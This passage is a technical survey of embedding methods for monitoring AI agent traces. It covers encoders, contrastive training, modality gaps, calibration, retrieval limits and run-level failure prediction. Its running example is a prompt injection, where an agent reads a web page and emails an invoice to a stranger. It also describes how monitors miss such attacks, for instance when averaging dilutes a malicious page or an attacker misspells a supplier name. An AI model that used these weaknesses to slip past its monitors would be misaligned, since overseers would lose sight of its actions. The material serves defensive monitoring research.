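Each vector has length 1, so cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the task and the opening of the invoice, it is $0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.936$, or about 0.94. For the task and the email, only the middle coordinate contributes, which gives $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

The email is far from the task and close to the page, which is the expected pattern for an injected instruction. Neither distance is enough by itself. The page is even further from the task than the email, so a monitor that checked only distance from the task would rank reading the page as more suspicious than sending the invoice. Closeness to a page is also normal when an agent summarises or quotes it. The two distances together are more informative, provided that the monitor also encodes any standing instructions.

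Averaging a long document into a single vector can almost completely hide an attack. Suppose, with the same vectors, that the malicious line is on one page of a 50-page contract. That page has the web page's vector, (0, 0.28, 0.96), and the other 49 pages have the invoice step's vector, (0.96, 0.28, 0). If the monitor compares the email with each page separately, it finds one page with a similarity of 0.94. If it averages the 50 vectors first, the contract's similarity to the email is 0.19, compared with 0.17 for a contract without the malicious page.

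An encoder whose window fits the whole contract wouldn't simply average the pages, but it would still have to represent them all with a fixed number of coordinates. Fang and Glass describe the same limit for requests that combine unrelated needs, such as a question about how rain affects retail sales, which requires both a weather service and a stock-market database.

### One ready-made encoder for everything

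The easiest way to get a shared space is to apply the same existing text encoder to every record. Gill et al. and Ayyad et al. both do this without modifying the encoder. This method needs only the text of the trace, with no training data or access to the agent's internals.

Embedding text may require sending it to another company. OpenAI runs text-embedding-3-large on its own servers, so a firm that uses it to monitor invoices has to send them to OpenAI. Nomic Embed v1.5 can run on consumer hardware, which is one reason Ayyad and colleagues chose it.

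The other drawback of a ready-made encoder is that its developers probably designed it for ordinary documents rather than traces. It will give every record a vector, but a similarity of 0.6 between two emails may not mean the same as 0.6 between an email and a web page.

### Training encoders on matched pairs

The alternative is contrastive training, which needs many pairs of texts that belong together, such as a request and the tool that fulfils it. Training moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of mismatched texts further apart. The usual loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is InfoNCE. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by van den Oord and colleagues and notes its use in CLIP, a model that puts images and captions in one space.

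*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs as follows, in slightly different notation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,k_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,k_j)/\tau)}$$

The vector $q_i$ belongs to the $i$-th request and $k_i$ to its correct match. The vectors $k_j$ are all the matches in the batch, and the $N-1$ that belong to other requests serve as wrong answers, or negatives. The function $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\exp$ makes every value positive, so we can read the fraction as the probability that the encoder gives to the correct match. Its negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The loss is the average of this value over all $N$ requests.

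The temperature $\tau$, a positive number, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.8 to its correct match and of 0.5 and 0.3 to two wrong ones. With $\tau = 1$, the correct match gets a probability of 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The lower temperature also gives the wrong match at 0.5 about seven times the weight of the one at 0.3, so training concentrates on the wrong matches most similar to the request.

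Taking the wrong answers from the same batch saves computation. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) considers it infeasible to compute the full loss for every example. But some of these "wrong" answers may be right, and the same survey warns that such false negatives are more likely in large batches and narrow subject areas. An agent that processes invoices all day works in a very narrow area. If a batch contains 50 requests to summarise invoices, each paired with the action of opening a file, InfoNCE will push each request away from 49 good matches.

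False negatives are not always a serious problem. *CAPMAS* (2026), a study of how agents delegate permissions, trained an encoder on requests and tools in batches of 128. Many requests needed several tools, so a batch could contain valid tools that the loss treated as wrong. The study also tried two losses designed for overlapping matches, but plain InfoNCE worked better. It suggests that pushing related tools apart might stop their vectors from collapsing into a single point.

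Random wrong answers are often too easy to tell from right ones. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which introduces an encoder for text and images, notes that a model can use most of its capacity on trivial distinctions and neglect the difficult ones. The remedy is to include hard negatives, which *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes as documents that look relevant but have no logical connection to the query. *MagicSelector* (2026), from the phone maker Honor, uses the wrong tools that its own ranking model scored highest. For the invoice agent, the email to a stranger would be a good hard negative for an instruction to email the bookkeeper, because only the recipient differs.

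### Requests, tools and agents in one space

Researchers have applied these methods most directly to tool retrieval. An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description, so search software embeds requests and tool descriptions in the same space and shows the agent only the tools whose descriptions are closest to its request.

Fang and Glass measured how much contrastive training helps. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder and 35 datasets containing about 44,000 tools. On test sets from the same sources as the training data, nDCG@10 rose from 43.3 to 57.2. On the other datasets, it rose only from 29.8 to 31.5, and in their web category it fell slightly. So if a company trains an encoder on its own traces, much of the benefit will probably disappear when its agents get unfamiliar tools.

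*Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025) added agents to the space. In this system, an "agent" can be a server that offers a set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to language models. Earlier systems often compared a request with a short description of each agent, so they could miss a useful tool if its agent's description was vague. Searching only for individual tools, however, ignores related tools that the same agent could provide for a later step.

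The researchers put the names and descriptions of both tools and agents into one index. Each tool's entry also names the agent that owns it. A search then works as follows:

1. It ranks all the entries by their similarity to the request and keeps the top $N$.
2. It goes down the list and replaces each tool with its owner, while agents stay as they are.
3. It skips any agent that is already in the results and stops once it has $K$ different agents.

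If the best three entries are a mail agent and two tools owned by another agent (a PDF reader and a spreadsheet tool), the search returns the mail agent and the tools' owner.

Lumer and colleagues tested this on LiveMCPBench, which has 70 servers, 527 tools and 95 questions. People had already divided the questions into steps, an average of 2.68 per question, and the system ran a separate search for each step. Recall@5, the share of correct agents that appear in the first five results, was 0.83. Two earlier systems, ScaleMCP and MCPZero, reached 0.74 and 0.70, and a keyword search reached 0.20.

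The researchers didn't train an encoder for the shared space. They tested eight existing ones, and recall ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for MCPZero. The headline improvement in recall is reported as either 19.4% or 17.7%, because the paper's abstract and list of contributions give different figures. Averaging the published results across the eight encoders gives a recall of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for MCPZero, an improvement of about 21%. The system also uses keyword search alongside vector search, so not all of its accuracy comes from embeddings.

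The experiment shows that short descriptions of different things can share a useful vector space without special training. Agent traces are harder to compare because they can include web pages that are thousands of words long and cover many topics. But the owner field is easy to adapt. A monitor that finds a suspicious email by its vector can use similar fields to trace it to the run, the agent and the account behind it.

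### Screenshots and page images

Some agents work from screenshots, which a text encoder can't process. Extracting the text first would lose the layout, the icons and the position of the button that the agent clicked. A multimodal encoder, which accepts both images and text, can put a screenshot in the same space as a written request.

*Universal Retrieval for Multimodal Trajectory Modeling* (2025) trained an encoder for runs on websites and other graphical interfaces, using 7,747 human demonstrations with 82,793 screens. The researchers wrote each action as an operation, a target and a value, such as clicking a particular button or typing text into a field. They then formed 714,628 matched pairs, for example a request with the run that fulfils it, or the first part of a run with the next screen. The encoder, built on a model that processes text and images together, beat the best earlier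 models by an average of 10.22 points in recall.

One type of pair matched each request with runs that had the same general purpose but different details, so a request to buy a children's T-shirt on Amazon could be paired with a run that ordered a printer on eBay. Such pairs are useful when an agent searches for a similar task to imitate, but they would be a poor choice for security monitoring because they could train the encoder to treat an email's recipient as an unimportant detail.

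Newer encoders offer alternatives to one vector per page. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes three models from Nvidia for searching images of documents, with between 4.4 and 8.8 billion parameters. They use late interaction, in which the query and the page each keep many vectors. For each query vector, the software finds the most similar vector on the page, then adds up these best matches:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\, q_i \cdot d_j$$

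Here $q_i$ are the query's vectors and $d_j$ the page's vectors. One line on a page can therefore match an email strongly even if the rest of the page is about something else. But the company has to store many vectors for every page, each with 2,560 to 4,096 numbers.

*UEmbed* (2026) combines an ordinary vector with a sparse one, in which each coordinate corresponds to an entry in the model's vocabulary. Most coordinates are zero, and a person can look up the others to see which terms two records share. An alarm could be much easier to explain with these shared terms than with a similarity score alone.

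Any encoder the company chooses should encode what the agent received. A screenshot won't show white text on a white background, but an agent that reads the page's source code will process it. Conversely, text extraction can miss an instruction inside a picture.

### Hidden states of a model that reads the trace

A language model converts each token into a vector at every layer as it reads. These vectors, called hidden states, can represent the records in place of an encoder's output. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use them to look for the earliest step that caused a group of agents to fail. A model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the trace without writing anything, and the software averages the hidden states over the tokens of each action:

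$$h_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in a_t} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $n_t$ is the number of tokens in action $a_t$, and $h_t$ is the vector for that action, which has 5,120 numbers for this model. We could also keep only the state at the last token, as *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) does to get one vector for a sequence of images and text.

A text encoder that processes records one at a time gives two identical emails the same vector, even if the address came from the clerk in one case and from a stranger's web page in the other. The model's hidden states would differ between the two cases because they depend on everything the model has read up to that point. But they come from a model trained to predict text, and Jin and colleagues had to train a further encoder on top of hidden states to separate faulty steps from the rest.

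That training also uses InfoNCE. The software makes two copies of a faulty step's vector, adds random noise to both and hides some of their coordinates. It treats the two copies as a matched pair and steps that didn't cause a failure as wrong answers. People or models still have to label the faulty steps first.

| Source of vectors | Example | Numbers per vector | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
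| Hosted text encoder | text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | The trace's text and permission to send it out |
| Local text encoder | Nomic Embed v1.5 | 768 | The trace's text and modest hardware |
| Encoder trained on pairs | The encoder in *CAPMAS* | Depends on the encoder | The encoder's weights, matched pairs and training hardware |
| Encoder for page images | Nemotron ColEmbed V2 | 2,560 to 4,096, with many vectors per page | Stored images and a graphics processor |
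| Hidden states | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | The trace's text and the reading model's weights |

The company must be able to run the reading model's weights, but the agent can be a closed commercial model because the reading model only processes the agent's trace. Using the agent's own hidden states would require access to its internals, which customers of closed models don't normally have. However, a separate reading model takes a lot of compute. Qwen3.5-27B has about 45 times as many parameters as the text encoder that Jin and colleagues compared it with, and it has to process the whole run in order.

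## When distances between different kinds of record can be trusted

Similarities between different kinds of record may be on different scales, even if one encoder produced all the vectors. Two records can lie close together because they mean the same thing, or because both are screenshots or both are JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

### Vectors that group by medium

The clearest measurements compare text with images. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of the documents in text collections with screenshots of the same text. They encoded everything with CLIP and searched with text queries. Although the content never changed, nDCG@10, a measure of search quality, fell from 0.22 with text alone to 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, then rose to 0.36 when all of them were.

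The few remaining text documents had ranked highest regardless of their content. To check this explanation, the researchers gave every screenshot a similarity of zero and recalculated the rankings. The resulting curve closely matched CLIP's.

This separation is called the modality gap. An encoder places different media in different regions of the space even when their content matches. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described it for images and text, with an explanation that starts with a "cone effect". A neural network with random weights sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two separate encoders start out with different cones, and contrastive training can preserve the distance between them.

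Others disagree about the cause. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) simulated training without the causes proposed in earlier work and still found a gap. They attribute it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and biased training data. The cause matters even for a trace without images, because if contrastive training alone can cause a gap, an encoder trained that way on requests and tools might separate the two even though both are text.

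Newer encoders still have trouble with collections that mix text and images. In *Chaos in the Text*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on images of charts and slides. They had a large model write a description of each image, then varied the share of images they replaced with descriptions. Nearly all the encoders did well on collections of only text or only images and much worse on mixtures. Adding irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a collection of images also lowered the scores sharply, while adding the same number of irrelevant images lowered them only slightly.

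All the queries were text, so this test can't show whether the encoders favour text in general or whichever medium the query uses. Either bias would be a problem for a monitor searching for the source of a suspicious email, because an ordinary text page could outrank the screenshot that contained the instruction.

### Code and tables

Most records in a trace are text, but they come in many formats. *UniCoR* (2025) measured how well encoders find code that does the same job as a given piece of code. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. It averaged 64.2% when both pieces were in Python and 49.8% when the search went from Python to Java. Similarly, plots in *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* (2026) show that code vectors tended to cluster by language before training to align the languages, and by task afterwards.

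*Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) examined how a table's vector changes when the table is written in another format. It divided each shift into a part common to all tables and a part that depended on the table. For SQL-style definitions, the common part was larger in all three datasets. These definitions seem to occupy their own region of the embedding space. Shuffling a table's rows or columns moved its vector in a less predictable direction.

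Yet *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) tried six ways of writing tables and found that search quality changed little. The two results are probably compatible. If all the candidates share a format, a common shift changes their scores by similar amounts, so their order stays the same. The shift distorts the ranking when the candidates are in different formats, as they are in a trace.

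### A separate scale for each pair of types

The simplest remedy is to leave the vectors alone and judge each similarity against others of the same kind. If $s$ is the similarity between a record of type $A$ and one of type $B$, the calibrated score is

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_{AB}}{\sigma_{AB}}$$

where $\mu_{AB}$ and $\sigma_{AB}$ are the average and standard deviation for ordinary pairs of those two types.

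In an invented example, a company's action–document pairs have a mean similarity of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its document–document pairs have a mean of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A similarity of 0.50 between an email the agent sent and a web page is $(0.50-0.30)/0.05 = 4$ standard deviations above the mean for its kind of pair. The same similarity between two web pages is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, since $(0.50-0.62)/0.08 = -1.5$. A monitor that used a single threshold of 0.55 would miss the email and, if the similarities follow a bell curve, flag about four in five ordinary pairs of pages.

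To judge whether an email copied something from a page, the company should compare their similarity with the ordinary similarity between actions and pages from unrelated runs. Pairs from the same run would include many real connections, which would raise the average similarity and make a suspicious match look normal.

Calibration needs no training, but it needs data for each kind of pair. Five types of record make 15 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same type, and some will be rare. A high score is also weaker evidence when it comes from many comparisons. On a bell curve, about 1 value in 30,000 lies more than 4 standard deviations above the average, so comparing a million pairs would produce roughly 30 such values by chance. Actual similarity scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Percentiles from past pairs avoid assuming a bell curve, but estimating a 1-in-10,000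 level takes well over 10,000 pairs.

### Centring each type

Centring subtracts the average vector of each record type from every vector of that type.

In an invented example, the first two coordinates represent content and the third represents the type of record. An email is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the page it copied is $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ and an unrelated action is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The email's similarity is −0.28 to the page and 0.64 to the unrelated action, so it appears closer to the action than to the page it copied. If the average action is $(0, 0, 0.8)$ and the average page is $(0, 0, -0.8)$, subtracting the average for each record's type leaves $(0.6, 0, 0)$ for both the email and the page and $(0, 0.6, 0)$ for the unrelated action. The email's similarity is then 1 to the page and 0 to the unrelated action.

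Li and colleagues applied this method to CLIP, and it flattened their curve and raised nDCG@10 by up to 26 points. Sun and colleagues found smaller benefits for some encoders. They compared searches in six image collections with searches in one mixed pool of text, images and combinations of the two:

| Encoder | Image collections, nDCG@10 | Mixed pool, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
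| CLIP-ViT-L/14, centred | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2, centred | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2, trained on matched views | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, trained on matched views | 80.5 | 73.9 |

The mixed pool merged all six collections, so it also contained more wrong answers. The medium therefore doesn't account for the whole difference between the two columns.

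Centring takes little computation, but the averages have to come from a representative sample. If nearly all the pages an agent reads are invoices, the average reflects their topic as well as their format, and subtracting it removes real similarity between records. Centring also does not remove any shift that varies from record to record. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two earlier studies in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes made results worse, so a company should first test centring on known matches from its own traces.

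### Rewriting records and training on matched views

Another remedy is to rewrite all records in one format before encoding them. *PseudoBridge* (2025) used pseudo-code, an informal description of a program's steps, to connect plain-language requests with code. Pseudo-code worked better than syntax trees, which retain details specific to each programming language. The equivalent for a trace would be to summarize its records in plain language, which would take extra work and could lose details.

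Training can address the scales directly, but Sun and colleagues point out that balanced data isn't enough if each medium has its own InfoNCE loss. Adding 0.3 to the similarity of every text candidate leaves the probabilities among them unchanged, so a loss that compares text only with text doesn't change either and can't correct the difference.

Their method, Trident, gives each query three correct answers (a document's text, its image and a combination of both) and makes them compete with the wrong answers in one calculation:

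$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in P\cup N}\exp(\text{sim}(q,j)/\tau)}$$

Here $P$ is the set of three correct views and $N$ is the set of wrong answers. The loss falls when the total probability of the correct views rises, and also when that total is spread more evenly among them. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.47, while 0.3 each gives 1.20 with the same total.

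In the mixed pool, this training raised Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B's score from 40.1 to 73.9, while training on the same data without the shared loss raised it only to 66.4. The method requires several versions of every training document and an encoder that the company can train. Sun and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter model to write their versions. A company could use the JSON, plain text and screenshot of the same web page, but the benefit may not carry over to tools absent from training.

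### Arbitrary choices behind cosine similarity

Similarities can be misleading even between records of the same type. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and item's vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates).

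Suppose a user's vector is $(2, 3)$ and two items have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine similarity of the items is 0. If we multiply the user's second coordinate by 10 and divide the items' by 10, the user becomes $(2, 30)$ and the items become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the items' cosine similarity is now 0.98.

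Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions, so the similarity depends on which one training happens to produce. In one special case, Steck and colleagues could choose a rescaling that gave every pair of different items a similarity of exactly 0. Another objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, fixes the scaling. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

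*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to training and proves that this ambiguity disappears if the vectors must have length 1. Steck and colleagues had already suggested a similar remedy, training the model on cosine similarity. Encoders trained with the cosine version of InfoNCE already meet the length requirement.

The warning applies more to hidden states, such as those Jin and colleagues took from a model trained to predict text. That training doesn't require the angle between two hidden states to measure similarity of meaning. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that an invertible linear transformation preserves all the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosine similarities. A classifier trained on hidden states may therefore work well even if raw distances between them mean little.

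### Sets of records that no query can retrieve

A vector of fixed length also limits which groups of records a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider $n$ records with vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. They suppose that for every possible set of $k$ records there is some query whose similarity to each record in the set is at least $2\gamma$ higher than its similarity to any record outside it. Their theorem states that this requires

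$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ records.

The proof is a packing argument. For any two different sets, some record must score above another under one set's query and below it under the other's. With the required margin, this is possible only if the two queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so there can be at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ queries.

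If the records a search should return must score at least 0.2 higher in similarity than the rest, embeddings of a million records need at least 12 dimensions for the search to be able to return any possible pair. Returning any possible set of 100 records takes at least 425 dimensions, and any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296, more than the 3,072 of text-embedding-3-large.

These are minimums, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly, with no text or encoder to constrain them. For all pairs among 100 records, the theorem requires 4 dimensions, but even this best case needed more than 18. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that 3,072 dimensions could handle all pairs among about 107 million records. A million runs of 100 steps, with two vectors per step, would produce 200 million vectors.

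No monitor needs every possible pair, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a particular search will fail. The researchers therefore built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents about what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents. The encoders they tested had trouble finding even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best encoder put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the first two places.

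The theorem can't explain the failure on 46 documents, because 12 dimensions were enough for that version when the vectors were adjusted directly, and the encoders had at least 1,024. Training an encoder on similar questions barely helped, which suggests a weakness in how encoders represent such facts rather than unfamiliar subject matter.

Other methods did better on LIMIT. BM25, a standard keyword search, came close to a perfect score, though its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents in the small version and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. These results favour combining methods for monitoring. For example, to find emails that went outside the company after the agent read an untrusted page, software can filter by tool, recipient and time, then use vectors to rank what remains.

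### Small changes with large consequences

An encoder that groups texts by topic is likely to place two records close together when their wording is nearly the same, even if the small difference changes what the agent does. For example, payments of €1,840 and €18,400 differ by one digit and the position of the comma. "Delete `invoices/old`" and "Delete `invoices`" differ by one folder name, and "do not send the file" differs from "send the file" mainly by the word "not".

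Changing one word in a long text can change its vector very little. If an encoder gave every word its own vector of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, and averaged them, replacing one word in a text of 100 different words with a new one would leave a similarity of 0.99. Real encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so the similarity could be higher or lower, but changing the recipient is likely to affect the vector of a longer email less.

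*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* reports related results for tables. One encoder, Qwen3-E4B, usually ranked a table from the right group first, scoring 0.76 to 0.86 depending on the format, but it scored only 0.19 to 0.26 for the exact table. It could match the subject but often failed to distinguish the target from closely related tables.

Some irrelevant changes to a text affect distances too much. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that encoders for search favour short documents, exact word matches, names near the beginning and names that occur repeatedly. Because they favour exact matches, the encoders failed to match "esteban goemz" with "estevao gomes". An attacker could exploit these biases, for example by misspelling a supplier's name to increase the distance between an email and the page that prompted it.

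Calibration and centring can't restore a detail that the embedding largely omits. It's safer to keep recipients, paths, amounts and account numbers in separate fields and compare them exactly. Negation is harder to check because it has no field of its own, so a language model may have to read the instruction.

### How completely search finds the right tools

Tool retrieval gives some idea of how well similarity works between requests and tool descriptions, which are different kinds of text. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result for a search encoder trained on ToolBench, a large collection of tools and requests. The encoder's recall@3 was 68.6%, but the first three results included every required tool for only 39.7% of requests. That difference isn't surprising, because a search that finds each tool independently with a probability of 0.686 would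 find both of two tools 47% of the time and all of three tools 32% of the time.

Near-duplicate tools can also crowd out other tools that a request needs. Hong and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants flights to Tokyo, a hotel, a weather forecast and a currency conversion. Three flight tools score 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87, the hotel tool 0.80, the weather tool 0.55 and the currency converter 0.32. The top four results therefore include three flight tools but leave out the weather tool and the currency converter. A monitor that flagged actions far from the request would probably also flag the currency conversion, even though the traveller asked for it.

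HYSET scores whole sets of tools, partly by how well the tools go together. It found the complete set in the first five results for 77.6% of requests, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier system.

Some of the apparent failures may be mistakes in the labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, note that test collections usually accept one combination of tools per request even when others would work. For a request to list historical events on a certain date, only one of five equivalent tools counted as correct.

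Zhu and colleagues used language models to search for equivalent answers to 7,360 requests and found an average of 5.3 valid combinations for each. Crediting the best match among them raised the average nDCG@10 of eight retrievers by 4.6 to 8.5 points. The score could not fall, because the original answer was still accepted, so only the size of the increase is informative. With the new labels, the measured benefit of training a 4-billion-parameter encoder on tools fell from 7.2 points to 3.8.

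The models judged whether tools were equivalent from their documentation, without running them, so some of the new labels may be wrong. In a further test on 568 ToolBench tasks, agents with the substitute tools succeeded more often than agents with the original ones, which suggests that many of the labels are right.

The study suggests that better labels would close only part of the gap. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of requests with a complete set in the first ten results, averaged over three categories, rose from 47% to 52%. The study used a different benchmark, so its results can't be used to correct the 39.7% figure.

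Dividing requests into parts and running one search per part helped more, raising the nDCG@10 of a smaller encoder by 12.6 points. The model that divided the requests had seen the correct tools, so this gain is an upper limit. Still, a monitor should probably compare each action with each part of the request, so that a currency conversion doesn't look suspicious in a request that is mostly about flights.

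### Changing the encoder

None of these remedies makes old vectors comparable with those from a new encoder, even if both have the same length. Applying the same rotation to every vector preserves the similarities between them, so two encoders can produce identical similarities among a set of records while giving each record a different vector. In two dimensions, a quarter turn moves $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so an email with the first vector from the old encoder and the second from the new one would have a similarity of 0 to itself.

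A new encoder therefore needs new averages, thresholds and calibration figures. Companies that use a hosted encoder can re-encode the same few hundred texts at regular intervals. If the texts' vectors change noticeably, the provider has probably changed the model.

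## Representing a whole run to predict failure and find its cause

Distances between single records can show that an email repeats a web page. Judging a whole run is harder because runs vary in length. The invoice run has four steps and another may have 100, so there is no obvious way to line up their vectors. A monitor can average the vectors, replace each one with a label for the group of similar steps it belongs to, or use a trained model that takes the whole sequence as input.

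### Averaging the steps

Averaging, or pooling, turns a run of any length into one vector:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the vector of step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The average ignores order, so an agent that checks a customer's identity and then issues a refund gets the same vector as one that takes the same two steps in reverse.

A single unusual step also nearly disappears. Suppose 19 steps of a run have the same vector $u$, the remaining step has a perpendicular vector $w$, and all the vectors have length 1. The average points in the direction of $19u + w$, and its cosine similarity to $u$ is

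$$\frac{19}{\sqrt{19^2+1^2}} = 0.9986$$

The run is therefore almost indistinguishable from one with 20 ordinary steps, even though one step has nothing in common with the rest. With 99 ordinary steps and one unusual one, the similarity is 0.99995. Ordinary runs of the same task probably differ from each other by more than that. But if half the steps are perpendicular to the rest, the similarity falls to 0.71, so pooling can reveal a run that has been off course for a long time.

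A weighted average can keep a rare step visible. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which predicts failures in dialogues and agent runs, trains one small network to score each turn and another to set that score's weight. Suppose 19 turns score 0.05 and one scores 0.95. The plain average is 0.095, but if the second network gives the high-scoring turn 89% of the weight, the result is 0.85. The networks learn from labelled runs which turns should get more weight, so this works best for kinds of failure that have happened before.

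### A run as a path through states

Clustering keeps the order of the steps. For each task, Gill and colleagues collected the steps of up to 50 runs, joined each action's vector to its observation's vector and grouped the results with HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points and, unlike k-means, doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. Each group becomes a state, and steps that fit no group share one extra state. A run is then a path through these states, such as "read an invoice, read a web page, send an email, answer".

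fastText, a simple text classifier, can treat these states as words. With only single states as input, it learns which states a run visited and how often. Adding pairs of consecutive states lets it distinguish "check identity, issue refund" from "issue refund, check identity". Gill and colleagues also tried sequences of up to five states.

Each task has its own states, so state 3 of a refund task is unrelated to state 3 of an invoice task. The extra state is a weakness for security monitoring because an unprecedented email to a stranger gets the same label as any harmless but unusual action.

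### Precog-RM

The third approach is to train an encoder for whole runs. Gill and colleagues built one called Precog-RM, which compares a run with a few earlier runs of the same task whose outcomes are known:

1. An unmodified text encoder embeds each action and observation, and a learned linear layer reduces each vector from 3,072 numbers to 128.
2. A small transformer with two layers adjusts each vector in light of all the others in the run.
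3. The model averages the adjusted vectors into a single vector $z$.
4. It averages the $z$ vectors of the known successes into a success prototype, $c_{\text{pass}}$, and those of the known failures into a failure prototype, $c_{\text{fail}}$.
5. It converts the new run's distances from the two prototypes into a probability of success.

The formula for the last step is

$$p(\text{pass}) = \frac{\exp(-\|z-c_{\text{pass}}\|)}{\exp(-\|z-c_{\text{pass}}\|)+\exp(-\|z-c_{\text{fail}}\|)}$$

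where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. If a run is at distance 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype, the probability of success is 0.73. If the second distance is 4, it is 0.95.

Precog-RM still averages the step vectors, but only after the transformer has compared the steps. One revealing action can change the vectors of all the other steps before the averaging, so the average doesn't necessarily dilute it.

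Training imitates this use. In each round, the software picks a task, draws four successful and four failed runs as labelled examples, and tests the model on four more of each. It then adjusts the linear layer and the transformer so that the model assigns higher probability to the correct outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, Precog-RM can classify runs of a new task without further training, given a few labelled examples.

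### How well the outcome can be predicted

Gill and colleagues tested the three approaches on three benchmarks. In Tau2-Bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. In BFCLv3, it has to make the right function calls over several turns. In AgentClinic, it plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Three models attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They measured AUROC within each task, so a classifier could not score higher by recognising which tasks were hard.

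The classifiers for pooled vectors and state paths learned from about 33 runs of each test task, and Precog-RM used the same runs for its known examples. One pooled-vector classifier checks whether a run's vector is nearer to the average of the successes or the average of the failures. The other can draw a curved boundary between successes and failures.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Pooled, nearest average | Pooled, curved boundary | State path, best setting | Precog-RM |
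|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| Tau2-Bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.862 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Tau2-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.777 |
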